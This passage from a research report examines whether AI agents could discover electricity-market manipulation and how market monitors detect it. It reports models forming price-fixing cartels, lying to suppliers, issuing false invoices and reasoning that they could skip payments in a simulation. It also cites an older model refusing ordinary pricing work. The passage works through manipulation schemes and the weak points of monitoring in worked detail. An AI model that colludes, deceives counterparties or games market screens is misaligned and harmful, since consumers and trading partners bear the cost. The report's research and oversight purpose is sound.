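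The overseer was another language model that read the sellers' messages, and the instructions warned that colluding sellers would lose their licenses. This lowered the price by about $4. But when the chief executive also demanded healthy margins, the warning had almost no effect.

This suggests that a line about compliance may not offset aggressive profit targets. However, the chief executive not only asked the sellers for profit but also told them that management was scoring them on their average price and would shut them down if their margins were too low. Because the instructions rewarded high prices directly, this result does not count as rediscovery.

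### Agents that run a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has studied a wider range of misconduct. In its Vending-Bench test, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Models' readiness to fix prices has changed abruptly from one release to the next. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would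 occur about one time in ten. In the report's five arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed collusion, and GPT-5.5 never accepted.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A regulator would therefore have learned little about Opus 5.5 by testing Opus 5.

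Opus 5.5 refused to collude but once lied to a new supplier, claiming that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it had actually paid. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned the most of the models compared, an average of $15,515. High profits therefore did not require deception, at least in selling drinks.

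Reece (2026), recounting a TechCrunch article, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol deceived rival models by persuading them to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then charging $2.14. The same tactic would work well in a power auction, where the cheapest offers sell first. It would also make agreements between such agents unstable.

*Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, describes an arena prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. That threat may also help explain the high rates of collusion in these tests.

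A model may also treat a simulation as harmless. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with real money, in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Within 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 had invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done. The company canceled the invoices, and none of the models earned any revenue. The invoices resemble Enron's sale of reserves it did not have, but false billing is a very simple fraud that requires no understanding of a market's rules.

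Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Coke*, studied agents whose simulated businesses were failing. They found that losses can change which tools an agent picks to recover money, and that it often picks harmful ones, such as activities on the dark web. This is a reason to test trading agents after bad months as well as good ones. But the researchers supplied the harmful options, so the agents did not have to devise the misconduct themselves.

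### When the model knows that something is illegal

An agent that knows the law may still break it. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs also found that the model would not commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does serious harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

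Electricity market manipulation would fall on the wrong side of that line. A virtual purchase made to raise the value of a transmission right looks like an ordinary bet, and nothing in the bid is false.

Knowledge can also make a model too cautious. When Fish and colleagues asked an older model, Claude 2.1, to set prices for a company with no competitors, it refused in two of three runs because its advice could "potentially manipulate prices". A power company could not use an agent that stopped bidding whenever prices were high.

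Refusals probably depend on whether the model recognizes what it is doing as manipulation. Price-fixing is well known, and an email proposing it is easy to recognize. A sequence of bids that exploits a make-whole payment is less familiar and harder to recognize. An agent might therefore refuse to repeat Enron's Death Star scheme but exploit a new, equally damaging loophole that nobody has written about.

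In a further test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid collusion had some effect on the agents. Asking a model whether it would help with collusion is less useful. Fish and colleagues received a reply from GPT-4 that it would not help a user collude, although GPT-4 agents had priced well above the competitive level in their experiments.

### Telling recall from rediscovery

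Researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's decision to particular documents in its training text, so Fish and colleagues could not say why their agents avoided price wars. They consider it plausible that published competition cases influence pricing agents, and that prosecuting collusion could therefore inadvertently teach agents to collude. FERC's detailed orders could likewise teach agents to manipulate electricity markets.

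An agent's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what influenced its bids. If an agent mentions Constellation before placing a losing bid, it has clearly recalled something, but it may still have done so if it doesn't mention it. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned price wars, yet the experiments with replaced plans suggested that concern about price wars influenced prices more widely.

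Renaming the products creates another problem with language models, because a real name can help an agent recall a known scheme or prompt it to refuse. If an agent exploits transmission rights in 60 percent of runs under their real name but only 20 percent under an invented one, it probably relied on recall. If the figures are reversed, it may have recognized the scheme under the real name and refused. If they are equal, the two effects may have canceled out, with some agents losing a useful memory and others a reason to refuse.

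A better approach is to change the rules so that the documented scheme loses money and a different one works. An agent that merely repeats what it has read will then make the wrong trade.

### A test in an unfamiliar market

None of these experiments can show whether an agent would discover a manipulation scheme that depends on how two power markets interact. A suitable test could present the invented grid as a water market. North and South would become two reservoirs, the power line a canal, and the transmission right a certificate for 200 units of water. Two auctions would take place each morning. Each would produce a price difference between the reservoirs, and the certificate would pay the smaller of the two differences.

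In the original scheme, buying 60 units in one auction lost $1,800 and raised the payout by $6,000. Here, that purchase would still lose $1,800 but add nothing to the payout, because the other auction's price difference stays small. An agent that buys 60 units in each auction loses $3,600 but collects the $6,000, for a net gain of $2,400. A model could still draw on its general knowledge of markets, but it would have to work out for itself that the second purchase is needed.

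The main version should tell the agent only to maximize profit. It should not threaten the agent, score it on prices or hint that a loophole exists. A second version should add a sentence saying that the agent must obey the law and not distort prices. That sentence should not describe the scheme, because an instruction such as "do not lose money in the auctions to raise the certificate's payout" would reveal it. The researchers would then compare how often the agent makes the paired purchases with and without the added sentence.

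Each version also needs a control in which the agent holds no certificate. If the agent never makes the paired purchases even with the certificate, the researchers should ask a separate copy of the model to calculate how much those purchases would earn. A correct answer would rule out poor arithmetic as the reason, though the agent might still have failed to think of the trade.

The test would need dozens of runs per version, because the same model often behaves differently between runs. The runs should be affordable. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year of Vending-Bench costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, so a hundred runs of similar length would cost roughly $10,000.

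The model might still behave differently because it suspects a test. In one Vending-Bench run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A power company could reduce this problem by giving its agent live market data and recording its bids without submitting them. These bids would not move prices, so the agent could not learn from their effects, but the company could see whether the agent tried to buy at a loss where it held a transmission right.

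## What is known about algorithms in live power markets

Software already chooses bids in live power markets, and officials in Australia and Britain have warned that it could learn to exploit them. Companies have collected questionable payments in some of these markets, but there is no public evidence that a learning program discovered how to obtain them.

### Automated bidding for batteries

Batteries are well suited to automated bidding because their owners must constantly decide whether to charge, discharge or wait. In Australia's National Electricity Market, the price changes every five minutes, and companies can revise the quantities in their bids until almost the last moment. They submitted well over a million bids in October 2021.

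That year, 15 providers sold software that chose and submitted bids without human involvement, according to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the AEMC, the commission that makes the Australian market's rules. The staff had also heard that some companies left the software running overnight with no trader on duty, although the rules require someone to be available.

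The paper calls Mosaic, a system sold by the battery company Fluence, the most prominent example. Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices from thousands of variables, then calculates the best bids for periods from the next five minutes to the next day. Fluence says in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that it had "optimised or contracted" 16 gigawatts of wind, solar and storage with Mosaic by September 2025. That figure is worldwide and may include plants that were not yet using the software.

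It's hard to find reliable figures for the share of bids that software chooses in Australia, Britain, California, Texas or Europe's intraday markets. European companies must notify the authorities if they trade algorithmically, so regulators there should at least know who does it. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) describes the use of AI across Britain's energy system as "partial rather than systemic", but that description covers everything from maintenance to grid planning.

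### What software can find without learning

Unlike the reinforcement-learning agents in the simulations, a program that forecasts prices and then calculates bids can estimate what a bid would earn without trying it. Suppose a battery can store 100 megawatt-hours, and the forecast price per megawatt-hour is $40 at noon and $120 in the evening. The program calculates that filling the battery at noon and selling everything in the evening would earn $8,000, ignoring losses.

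Now suppose that selling only 80 megawatt-hours would raise the evening price to $160. The battery would then earn $9,600, but a program that treats the forecast as fixed will never discover this, because it calculates every sale at $120 and selling less always appears to earn less. If the owner adds an estimate of how the battery's own sales affect the price, the same program will withhold 20 megawatt-hours on its first day.

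The same applies to loopholes in payment rules. A program whose profit formula includes make-whole payments can calculate which bids would increase them, without trial and error. If the formula omits these payments, the program doesn't choose bids to increase them.

Companies can also look for loopholes offline. Australia's market operator sells access to a copy of the software that decides which plants run. A company could use it to test thousands of strange bids without losing money on the ones that fail, although the copy would not show how rivals respond.

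### California's payments to batteries

The closest parallel to a documented scheme comes from California, where the grid operator, CAISO, gives batteries the same kind of make-whole payments that JP Morgan collected for its gas plants. CAISO designed these payments for plants that, unlike batteries, are expensive to start.

The first problem involved regulation down, a service in which a battery stands ready to absorb surplus power and so needs enough empty space to store it. In an example from FERC (2024), a battery can hold 38 megawatt-hours and stores 85 percent of the power it takes in. Charging at 40 megawatts for an hour would add 34 megawatt-hours, so the battery can provide 40 megawatts of the service only if it starts with 4 megawatt-hours or less.

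If the battery actually holds 30 megawatt-hours, CAISO's software has to make it discharge 26 first. If the owner has asked for $500 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $40, CAISO would cover the $460 difference for each megawatt-hour discharged, a total of $11,960. The owner can therefore raise the payment by asking for more, without the usual risk of losing the sale.

CAISO and its market monitor found that some batteries had received "large and unwarranted" payments by combining regulation down with high bids. FERC approved a correction in November 2022, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC accepts CAISO proposal to correct payment overcollections by storage resources* (2022). In a later proposal, *Storage Bid Cost Recovery and Default Energy Bids Enhancements* (2024), CAISO said the payments had encouraged high bids that made the market less efficient.

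In December 2024 FERC also approved fines on a battery owner, Sonoran West Solar Holdings. *FERC Approves Fines on Batteries for Misleading Bids in CAISO* (Burnett, 2024) reports that the company submitted misleading figures for its batteries' initial charge, which led to undue make-whole payments. In the example above, an owner who reported 4 megawatt-hours instead of 30 would qualify for the full 40 megawatts of regulation down.

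The second problem arose when a battery sold power a day ahead but had too little energy left to deliver it. Suppose it sold 10 megawatt-hours for 7 p.m. but is empty by then, and the real-time price is $300 per megawatt-hour. It has to buy the power back for $3,000. In simplified form, CAISO treated the battery's real-time bid as the cost it had saved by not delivering, and paid it the buyback cost minus that saving. The payment would be $2,500 with a bid of $50 per megawatt-hour and $3,500 with a bid of minus $50, although the battery could not have delivered anything at either price.

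In CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (2025), its market monitor explained that the rules shielded batteries from real-time prices in these cases. This gave their owners a reason to submit bids that did not reflect the stored energy's value. CAISO also warned FERC that owners might use such bids to inflate the payments further.

Batteries received about $58 million in make-whole payments between January 2022 and September 2024, according to FERC's *Order accepting tariff revisions* (2025). *CAISO* (Anand, 2025), an analysis for the research firm Modo Energy, puts the total for the first eight months of 2024 at over $12 million. Those payments added about 4 percent to the batteries' wholesale revenue. Neither total measures manipulation, because a battery can also run short of energy after honest bids and a bad forecast.

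Since December 1, 2024, CAISO has limited the bids it uses to calculate bid cost recovery payments to batteries. Its head of market monitoring accepted this only as a temporary measure (Hildebrandt, 2024, *Comments on Management's proposed changes to bid cost recovery rules for batteries*). In January 2026, the market monitor still considered the payments a top priority (CAISO, 2026, *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling Updated Discussion and Issue Paper*).

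### Who chose the Californian bids

Neither CAISO nor FERC appears to have said publicly whether people or software chose these bids. CAISO attributes the risk to "scheduling coordinators", the companies that submit bids for plants and batteries. A trader at one of these companies could have read the payment rules and spotted the opportunity, as JP Morgan's staff did, or a program could have calculated it from the same rules or learned it from past payments. Some owners may not have been trying to increase the payments.

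Investigators can't distinguish between these explanations from the payments alone. They would also need to know whether the bidding program's profit formula included make-whole payments, and whether anyone had told the program which bids to make. Without that information, the Californian case shows that batteries can be used to profit from a loophole much like JP Morgan's, but not that an algorithm rediscovered it.

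High bids from batteries are also harder to interpret than high bids from gas plants. The owner of a battery that charged at $30 may reasonably bid $120 at noon if they expect to sell at that price in the evening. The academic slides *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds* describe how difficult it is to separate this legitimate withholding from the use of market power. The battery's true cost depends on a price forecast, so its owner can defend a high bid by citing an optimistic forecast.

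### The Australian warning about collusion

The AEMC staff paper is about tacit collusion rather than payment loopholes. The staff wrote it in July 2024, but the commission released it only in September 2025 (WattClarity, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*, 2025).

The paper's evidence concerns the market's structure. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80 percent of the electricity in 2023, and congestion can give a few of them temporary market power in a region. The operator publishes detailed data on grid limits every five minutes. Some vendors sell software that uses the data to work out how much each competitor is due to produce for the rest of the day, which would help a producer notice when a rival has undercut it.

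The paper gives a hypothetical example in which every generator moves 10 percent of its cheaper supply to a higher price. Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts that cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market price is $60, so it earns a profit of $10,000 an hour. If it prices 100 megawatts out of the market and no other company does the same, its hourly profit falls to $9,000. If the others do the same and the price rises to $80, its hourly profit rises to $27,000. The AEMC's staff are particularly concerned about this strategy because each company risks so little.

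However, each company also has a reason to cheat. At $80, it could earn an extra $3,000 an hour by selling its last 100 megawatts, as long as the price held. The strategy therefore still needs a way to punish cheating, and the paper doesn't report that any Australian company or program has done this. The paper argues that software makes collusion easier partly because code is static and commits a company to a strategy that rivals can predict. This fits a fixed pricing rule, but a program that keeps learning can change its strategy.

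Companies that sell batteries and bidding software dispute the comparison with pricing algorithms in other markets. Fluence says today's Australian bidding systems are "fundamentally different" from the systems the AEMC paper cites. The company has an interest in saying so, but its objection has some merit. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to punish price cuts by experimenting against each other, and a program that only forecasts prices and calculates bids would not learn that way.

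WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* raises a different objection, that restricting bidding software could protect the large incumbents. Software plays a key role in how batteries bid, and new batteries are making the market less concentrated. This is probably the strongest argument for leaving automated bidding alone. It would be weaker if many of the new batteries used the same software provider, because they might then bid in much the same way despite having different owners.

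### Britain's review and its flexibility payments

In September 2026 the British government published *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2026), a review by Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy. The review covers AI in grid operation and planning, benefits for consumers, and the governance of increasingly autonomous systems. It drew on about 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews.

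Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that the startup Open Climate Fix halved the errors in the grid operator's solar forecasts, saving £30 million a year.

The review's warnings about manipulation describe what software could do. *AI蓄意偷电* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, relays Bloomberg's account of them. One is that household devices could inflate their own baselines. If Britain's grid operator usually pays households to cut their consumption at 7 p.m., software could run heat pumps or charge home batteries at that hour on earlier days.

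A household would hardly bother to do this by hand for 50 pence a time, but a company using software to control 100,000 homes would gain £50,000 each time. The reward might also arrive within days, whereas Rumford's paper mill profited from its false baseline for months. A short delay would make the scheme easier for a learning agent to discover.

According to the article, AI is already deliberately stealing electricity on a large scale. But the article names no company, program or household, so it is not evidence of an actual case. On the day the review came out, the UK government asked companies and researchers, in its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), whether market rules would still work when machines coordinate. That document didn't report any cases of manipulation either.

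The review also warns that separate AI agents could collude tacitly, and calls on the energy regulator, Ofgem, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to develop ways of monitoring algorithms. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) also says that advanced systems told to maximize profit may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. It cites studies including the simulations by Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues discussed earlier, so it adds little independent evidence about power markets.

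Britain has a dispute over flexibility payments, but it concerns a different kind of company. According to Faversham House's *All about that baseline* (2026), one supplier, SEFE Energy, accounted for more than £14.3 million of almost £18.9 million claimed under a scheme meant mainly for customers' batteries and car chargers. A competing company, Axle Energy, traced most of the increase in claims to a few large assets, probably gas-fired generators. Octopus Energy, another supplier, suggested the scheme could cost £345 million in 2027.

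Axle complained that the rules allowed this, and it proposed changing them. The dispute shows that a payment rule can attract large claims from plants it was not designed for, but it doesn't involve the coordinated household devices that Yu's review warns about. Nothing in the dispute indicates that software found the opportunity.

In 2019, Ofgem fined two British household energy suppliers that had agreed to leave each other's customers alone, along with the firm whose software they had used, as Bird & Bird's *Ofgem publishes customer-sharing competition infringement decision* explains. People made the agreement, and the software only helped them carry it out.

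### What happened at German petrol stations

The main evidence that pricing algorithms have raised prices in a real market comes from petrol. In a 2020 working paper, the economist Stephanie Assad and co-authors studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. According to the AEMC paper, they found that average margins rose by 9 percent at stations that adopted the software, and by 29 percent where only two stations shared a postcode.

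Two details make collusion a plausible explanation. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. The increase also took about a year to appear, as we might expect if the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

But Assad and co-authors could not see which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Some stations may have changed their behavior for other reasons, and some may have adopted the software without a visible change.

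The researchers also could not see what the software did. If one station cuts its price and its rival matches the cut within minutes, the first station gains almost no customers and has little reason to try again. Software that simply matches a rival's prices could therefore raise margins without learning. The delay of about a year is some evidence against this explanation, although managers may have taken time to find the best settings.

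People can achieve the same result without algorithms. The AEMC paper cites a study by Byrne and de Roos of petrol stations in Perth, Australia, where BP led price increases that its competitors learned to follow. Margins rose by up to 57 percent between 2010 and 2015. The stations had detailed information about one another's prices, including the next day's prices.

The German result is most relevant to power markets that publish a lot of recent data, like Australia's, because petrol stations can see their rivals' prices at any time. In most day-ahead auctions, generators cannot see one another's offers before the auction closes. The result is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it does little to show whether an agent would discover increase-decrease gaming or a make-whole scheme.

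### Why there are no confirmed cases

No regulator appears to have confirmed that a learning agent discovered a power-market manipulation scheme on its own, possibly because few such agents have had the opportunity. If most bidding programs calculate their bids from forecasts rather than learning how to bid, we can infer little from the lack of cases about what learning agents would do.

Regulators might also have missed a case. *Open market monitoring project* (Energy Consumers Australia, 2026) describes an Australian project, still under way in July 2026, to develop methods for detecting algorithmic collusion, so the tools are still immature. Investigations are also slow. TransAlta's first timed outage was in 2010 and it settled in 2015, so regulators might not confirm a scheme that an agent found in 2025 until the end of the decade.

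Even a successful investigation might not identify the agent's role. FERC can penalize a company for its bids without publishing how the company chose them, and an operator can close a loophole without investigating anyone. The Californian payments led to two rule changes, but the public still doesn't know whether software generated any of the bids.

The lack of confirmed cases should change our minds little if regulators are unlikely to confirm one. Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that a learning agent has already found such a scheme, and a 10 percent chance that regulators would have confirmed it by now if so. The lack of a confirmed case should lower the first estimate only to about 47 percent. With a 90 percent chance of confirmation, the estimate would fall to about 9 percent.

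## How market monitors look for manipulation

Some of market monitors' tests run inside the auction software and correct an offer before it can set a price. These mostly deal with market power. Other tests search completed trades for suspicious patterns, and a person then has to find out whether there is an innocent explanation. Monitors depend mainly on these searches to catch schemes like Constellation's or JP Morgan's, in which each bid looked ordinary on its own.

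### Who watches, and what they can see

Each of the six organized US electricity markets that FERC regulates has a market monitor. PJM's is an outside company, while California's is a department of CAISO. The monitor sees the bids, offers and outage notices that the operator receives, but it can't fine anyone. According to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025), a monitor must refer a case to FERC whenever it has reason to believe that someone has broken the rules. The referral must describe the conduct, the dates, the rule in question and the effect on the market.

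Monitors can also refer the grid operator itself to FERC. In one recent case, FERC investigated whether an operator had broken its rules by initially failing to give its monitor some documents. FERC found no sign that the failure was deliberate, but the case shows how much a monitor depends on the operator for evidence.

FERC has had its own surveillance division since 2012. On an average day, the six operators send it about 39 gigabytes of data on bids, offers and results. It also gets access to about 4,800 new electronic tags a day, the records companies use to schedule power between grids. Companies that sell at market prices report their sales to it every quarter. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and swaps, gives FERC part of its data on large traders' positions. Without the position data, an analyst may mistake a losing virtual trade for bad luck, because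 they can't see the swap whose value it was meant to raise.

In the European Union, exchanges and brokers have to monitor the trades they arrange and report suspicious ones to the national regulator and to ACER, the EU agency that coordinates energy regulators. The national regulator investigates and imposes penalties. ACER also collects data on trades and orders. Before the EU revised the reporting rules in April 2026, data on exchange trades had to reach ACER by the next working day, and data on individually negotiated contracts within a month.

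A 2024 reform gave ACER the power to investigate cross-border cases itself. ACER planned to begin these investigations in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ACER unveils how it will conduct cross-border investigations* (2026).

### Testing whether a seller is pivotal

Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts, all the plants together can supply 11,500, and one company owns 2,000 of that. The residual supply index is the share of demand that everyone else could meet:

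RSI = (total supply − the company's supply) / demand = (11,500 − 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.95

A company with an index below 1 is pivotal. Here, the operator needs at least 500 megawatts from the company, whatever it charges.

PJM uses a stricter version that removes three suppliers at once: the company it is testing and the two largest others. If those two own 1,500 and 1,000 megawatts, the index falls to 0.70. Even a company with 100 megawatts fails, because removing it and the two largest suppliers leaves 7,900 megawatts, an index of 0.79. The company would pass only if the total supply were more than 13,600 megawatts.

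PJM applies this test to congested lines rather than the whole market, and counts only the power that can relieve the congestion. If a seller fails, PJM can replace its price with an estimate of the plant's cost, which may include a margin of 10 percent.

The invented grid shows why the stricter version can be useful. When the line is full, the South needs 150 megawatts from its own plants, and C and D can each supply 200. C's index in the simple test is 200/150, or 1.33, so C isn't pivotal. C could still raise the price from $50 to $79, because D costs $80. C would fail PJM's version, because removing both plants leaves no local supply.

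PJM's version also catches small sellers that could not move the price alone, though capping their offers near cost does little harm to those already offering near cost. Neither version, as calculated here, accounts for power a company has sold in advance. Duke's behavior in California suggests that such sales can matter more than a company's size.

### Comparing an offer with a reference level

New York's grid operator focuses on the offer itself. It keeps a reference level for each plant, an estimate of the price the plant's owner would offer under competition. Where possible, the operator bases this on the plant's accepted offers from the past 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices.

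Under New York's standard thresholds, an offer fails the conduct test if it is more than 300 percent or $100 per megawatt-hour above the reference level, whichever is lower. The software then runs the auction again with the reference level in place of the offer. The offer fails the impact test if it raised the price by more than 200 percent or $100, whichever is lower. The operator replaces only offers that fail both tests.

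Plant C has a reference level of $50, so it can ask for up to $150 without failing the conduct test. If D is closed and C asks for $1,000, the price is $1,000 in the first run and $50 in the second. The offer fails both tests, so the operator replaces it with $50. If D is available and C asks for $160, the offer fails the conduct test, but C doesn't sell. The price is $80, only $30 higher than in the second run, so the offer stands.

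These thresholds leave plenty of room for market power, because with D closed, C could ask for $149 and keep it. New York therefore uses a lower threshold in areas where congestion is common, such as New York City:

threshold = 0.02 × average price × 8,760 / congested hours per year

With an average price of $50 and 1,000 congested hours, the threshold is $8.76 above the reference level, so C's offer of $79 would fail. A plant that raised the price by $8.76 in each of those hours would raise the year's average price by $1, or 2 percent. With only 100 congested hours, the threshold is $87.60 above the reference level, and the offer of $79 would pass.

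The weak point is the reference level. An owner who asks for slightly more every month can raise a reference level that depends on past offers. If the operator calculates the level from costs instead, it needs a good estimate of those costs, which is especially hard to get for batteries.

European day-ahead auctions mostly have no equivalent of these corrections, so regulators there rely on examining trades afterwards.

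### Taking away the profit on a transmission right

PJM has another automatic rule, which works after the auction and doesn't change prices. It applies when a transmission right holder's virtual trades add substantially to congestion on a line that affects the right's value, and the price difference between the right's two points is larger in the day-ahead market than in the real-time market. The holder then forfeits the profit on the right for that hour, which is the payout minus the right's cost.

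On the invented grid, the trader with the 200-megawatt right pushed the day-ahead price difference up to $50, while the real-time difference stayed at $20. The right paid $10,000. If it had cost $3,500 an hour, the trader would forfeit the $6,500 profit and be left with the $1,800 loss on the virtual purchase. Without the scheme, the trader would have made a $500 profit on the right.

PJM's rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove what the trader intended, but it can penalize honest traders. For several years, it applied even if the virtual trades raised the transmission right's value by only one cent. FERC ordered PJM to change that threshold in 2021 because it could penalize harmless trades. The rule doesn't compensate customers who paid the inflated price. It also covers only transmission rights, so a trader could avoid it by holding swaps, as Constellation did in New York.

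### Searching for trades that lose money on purpose

FERC searches more widely for losing trades that help another position. In simplified form, an analyst adds up what a company earned on its virtual trades at each point of the grid, then looks for contracts whose value depends on the price there. In an earlier example, a purchase that lost $150 an hour raised the value of a transmission right by $1,500. One such hour is weak evidence of manipulation, but a screen could flag a company whose trades lost money for weeks and always moved the price in the direction that helped a larger position.

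In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), FERC ran 160 electricity screens and dashboards every month, covering more than 44,000 pricing points. Many of the patterns FERC looks for match past manipulation schemes.

| Pattern | Earlier case that it fits |
| --- | --- |
| Virtual trades that lose money | Constellation, Louis Dreyfus |
| Fixed-price sales or purchases that lose money outside the auctions | Barclays |
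| Unusually large payments outside the market price | JP Morgan |
| Odd behavior by batteries or demand-response customers | Rumford, Sonoran West |

With so many pricing points, even a very good screen produces many false alarms. If honest trading had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a screen at each pricing point each month, that screen alone would raise about 44 false alarms a month.

False alarms can look convincing. One company bought virtual power at two trading hubs in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central United States. It also held a much larger quantity of transmission rights that gained from higher prices at those hubs. All its virtual trades in the month FERC examined benefited its position in those rights, and the pattern was long-standing. After calling the company and requesting data, FERC concluded that the trades were a genuine hedge, tied to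 contracts to buy power from particular plants.

Another company sold power at a loss at Palo Verde, a trading hub in Arizona, while holding a much larger position that gained from lower prices. This resembled Barclays' scheme, but the company did it in only one month, when few companies were trading there, and its average price was close to everyone else's. FERC closed that inquiry too.

### Checking payments and outages

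FERC looks for abuse of make-whole payments by comparing each plant with similar ones. In one month, a gas-fired plant received more in these payments than any other generator, mostly because it offered the output of an extra burner at nearly twice its reference level. The reference level was wrong. The owner explained that it had not updated the level and that the offer was close to the plant's real costs.

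JP Morgan's plants would probably have stood out in the same comparison. On the September day described earlier, one unit received more than twice as much in make-whole payments from CAISO as it earned in the market.

Monitors check for physical withholding by comparing the capacity a plant was required to offer with the capacity it did offer and the breakdowns it reported. PJM's monitor referred Stronghold Digital Mining to FERC for not offering a plant's full capacity. The company had kept some of the power to mine cryptocurrency. It paid a penalty of $741,365 and gave up $678,635 in profits.

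The timing of outages is much harder to judge. Suppose a plant is broken 5 percent of the time but was out of service in 8 of the year's 20 most expensive hours. If outages occurred independently from hour to hour, the chance of missing 8 or more of those hours would be about one in 350,000. But a single two-day breakdown during a heatwave could easily cover all 8 hours, so an investigator has to check the repair records.

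FERC also checks the terms of an offer other than its price. An owner who claims that a plant needs a day's notice to start can keep it from running without asking for a high price. For the market as a whole, FERC tracks 35 statistical indicators of market power across 59 regions and trading hubs.

### From an alert to a penalty

When a screen flags a trade, FERC's analysts first look for an explanation in ordinary market conditions, and they usually find one. In fiscal 2025 they documented 1,920 reviews of electricity trading. They opened in-depth inquiries into 36 of these and referred 10 for investigation, or about one review in 200. They closed 21 inquiries, and 5 were still open at the end of the year.

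The 1,920 reviews had already been selected from a larger set of alerts. In fiscal 2023, FERC reviewed several hundred thousand gas and electricity alerts and opened 19 investigations from all sources, according to JD Supra. If there were 300,000 alerts, at most one in about 16,000 led to an investigation. FERC has since stopped publishing the number of alerts because it is replacing fixed screens with dashboards that analysts can adjust, so outsiders can no longer calculate even this rough false-alarm rate.

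Referrals from market monitors lead to investigations far more often, presumably because the monitors have already ruled out most innocent explanations. FERC received 22 referrals in fiscal 2025, and 16 of them were sources for the 24 investigations it opened that year. Big cases rarely begin with a company reporting its own conduct. According to the lawyer Skučas, none of FERC's public settlements in 2025 did.

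Most investigations end without a penalty. In fiscal 2025, FERC closed 17 without action and settled 11, for a total of $36.57 million. These figures also include cases about gas and dams. Several of the closed cases closely resembled schemes that FERC has penalized in the past:

- A company placed large virtual sales that may have lowered day-ahead prices and helped a bigger financial position. FERC's investigators took sworn testimony and analyzed a lot of data, then concluded that it would be difficult to prove a violation.
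- A company may have run a plant at a loss to cause congestion and increase the income from its transmission rights. The investigators found that the evidence did not support this.
- A wind farm's owner asked for inflated prices that might have helped its other plants. The investigators decided that the offers were a mistake.
- A demand-response customer may have shifted its own generation to inflate its baseline. The investigators found too little evidence to continue.

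We can't tell from these outcomes how accurate the screens and referrals are. Some of the companies were probably innocent, and others may have done what the monitors suspected without leaving proof.

Annual penalty totals don't reliably show how much manipulation FERC finds, because one case can be far larger than the rest. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient, which sold claimed energy savings to grid operators, to pay $1.1 billion, according to Troutman Energy Report. That is about 30 times the total for settled investigations in fiscal 2025.

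The same month, FERC approved a settlement with Terra-Gen over two California wind farms with batteries. According to McGuireWoods, FERC's staff found that Terra-Gen's offers of reserve services had violated the anti-manipulation rule and that the company had failed to disclose the conduct in a compliance report. In its twentieth annual enforcement report, issued in November 2026, FERC emphasized protecting consumers from fraud and manipulation that raise energy costs.

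Cases can take a decade. In May 2015, three complaints challenged the results of a Midwest auction that pays power plants for being available. FERC ruled on the complaints, but a federal appeals court sent the case back to the agency in 2021. In the summer of 2025, the power company Dynegy agreed to pay $38 million.

### Suspicious trades in Europe

European exchanges and brokers sent 204 reports of suspicious trades in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, according to ACER's *National regulatory authorities' activities related to suspicious transactions and order reports* (2026). This doesn't mean that manipulation doubled, because many of the new reports concerned companies that may have failed to publish inside information, and exchanges and brokers were still adapting to new duties.

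ACER rated 98 percent of the reports as good or fair. It scored them partly on completeness, such as whether they named the product and the dates, so the rating doesn't measure how often the suspicions were correct. Some national regulators said they wanted more analysis of what the trader had done and how it affected the market.

By the end of January 2026, regulators had taken only 22 percent of the cases from the 2025 reports beyond a first review. Some regulators blamed staff shortages and weak computer systems. Others said national law gave them too little time before a case expired. In 2025, ACER itself received €7.6 million in fees late and had to put much of its purchasing on hold, according to its *Consolidated annual activity report 2025* (2026).

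The number of open gas and electricity cases has stayed high. ACER had 416 potential breaches under review in the second quarter of 2025, according to MLex's *EU energy regulator says it reviewed 416 market abuse cases* (2025). The number rose to 456 by the end of the year, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025*, and was 453 in mid-2026.

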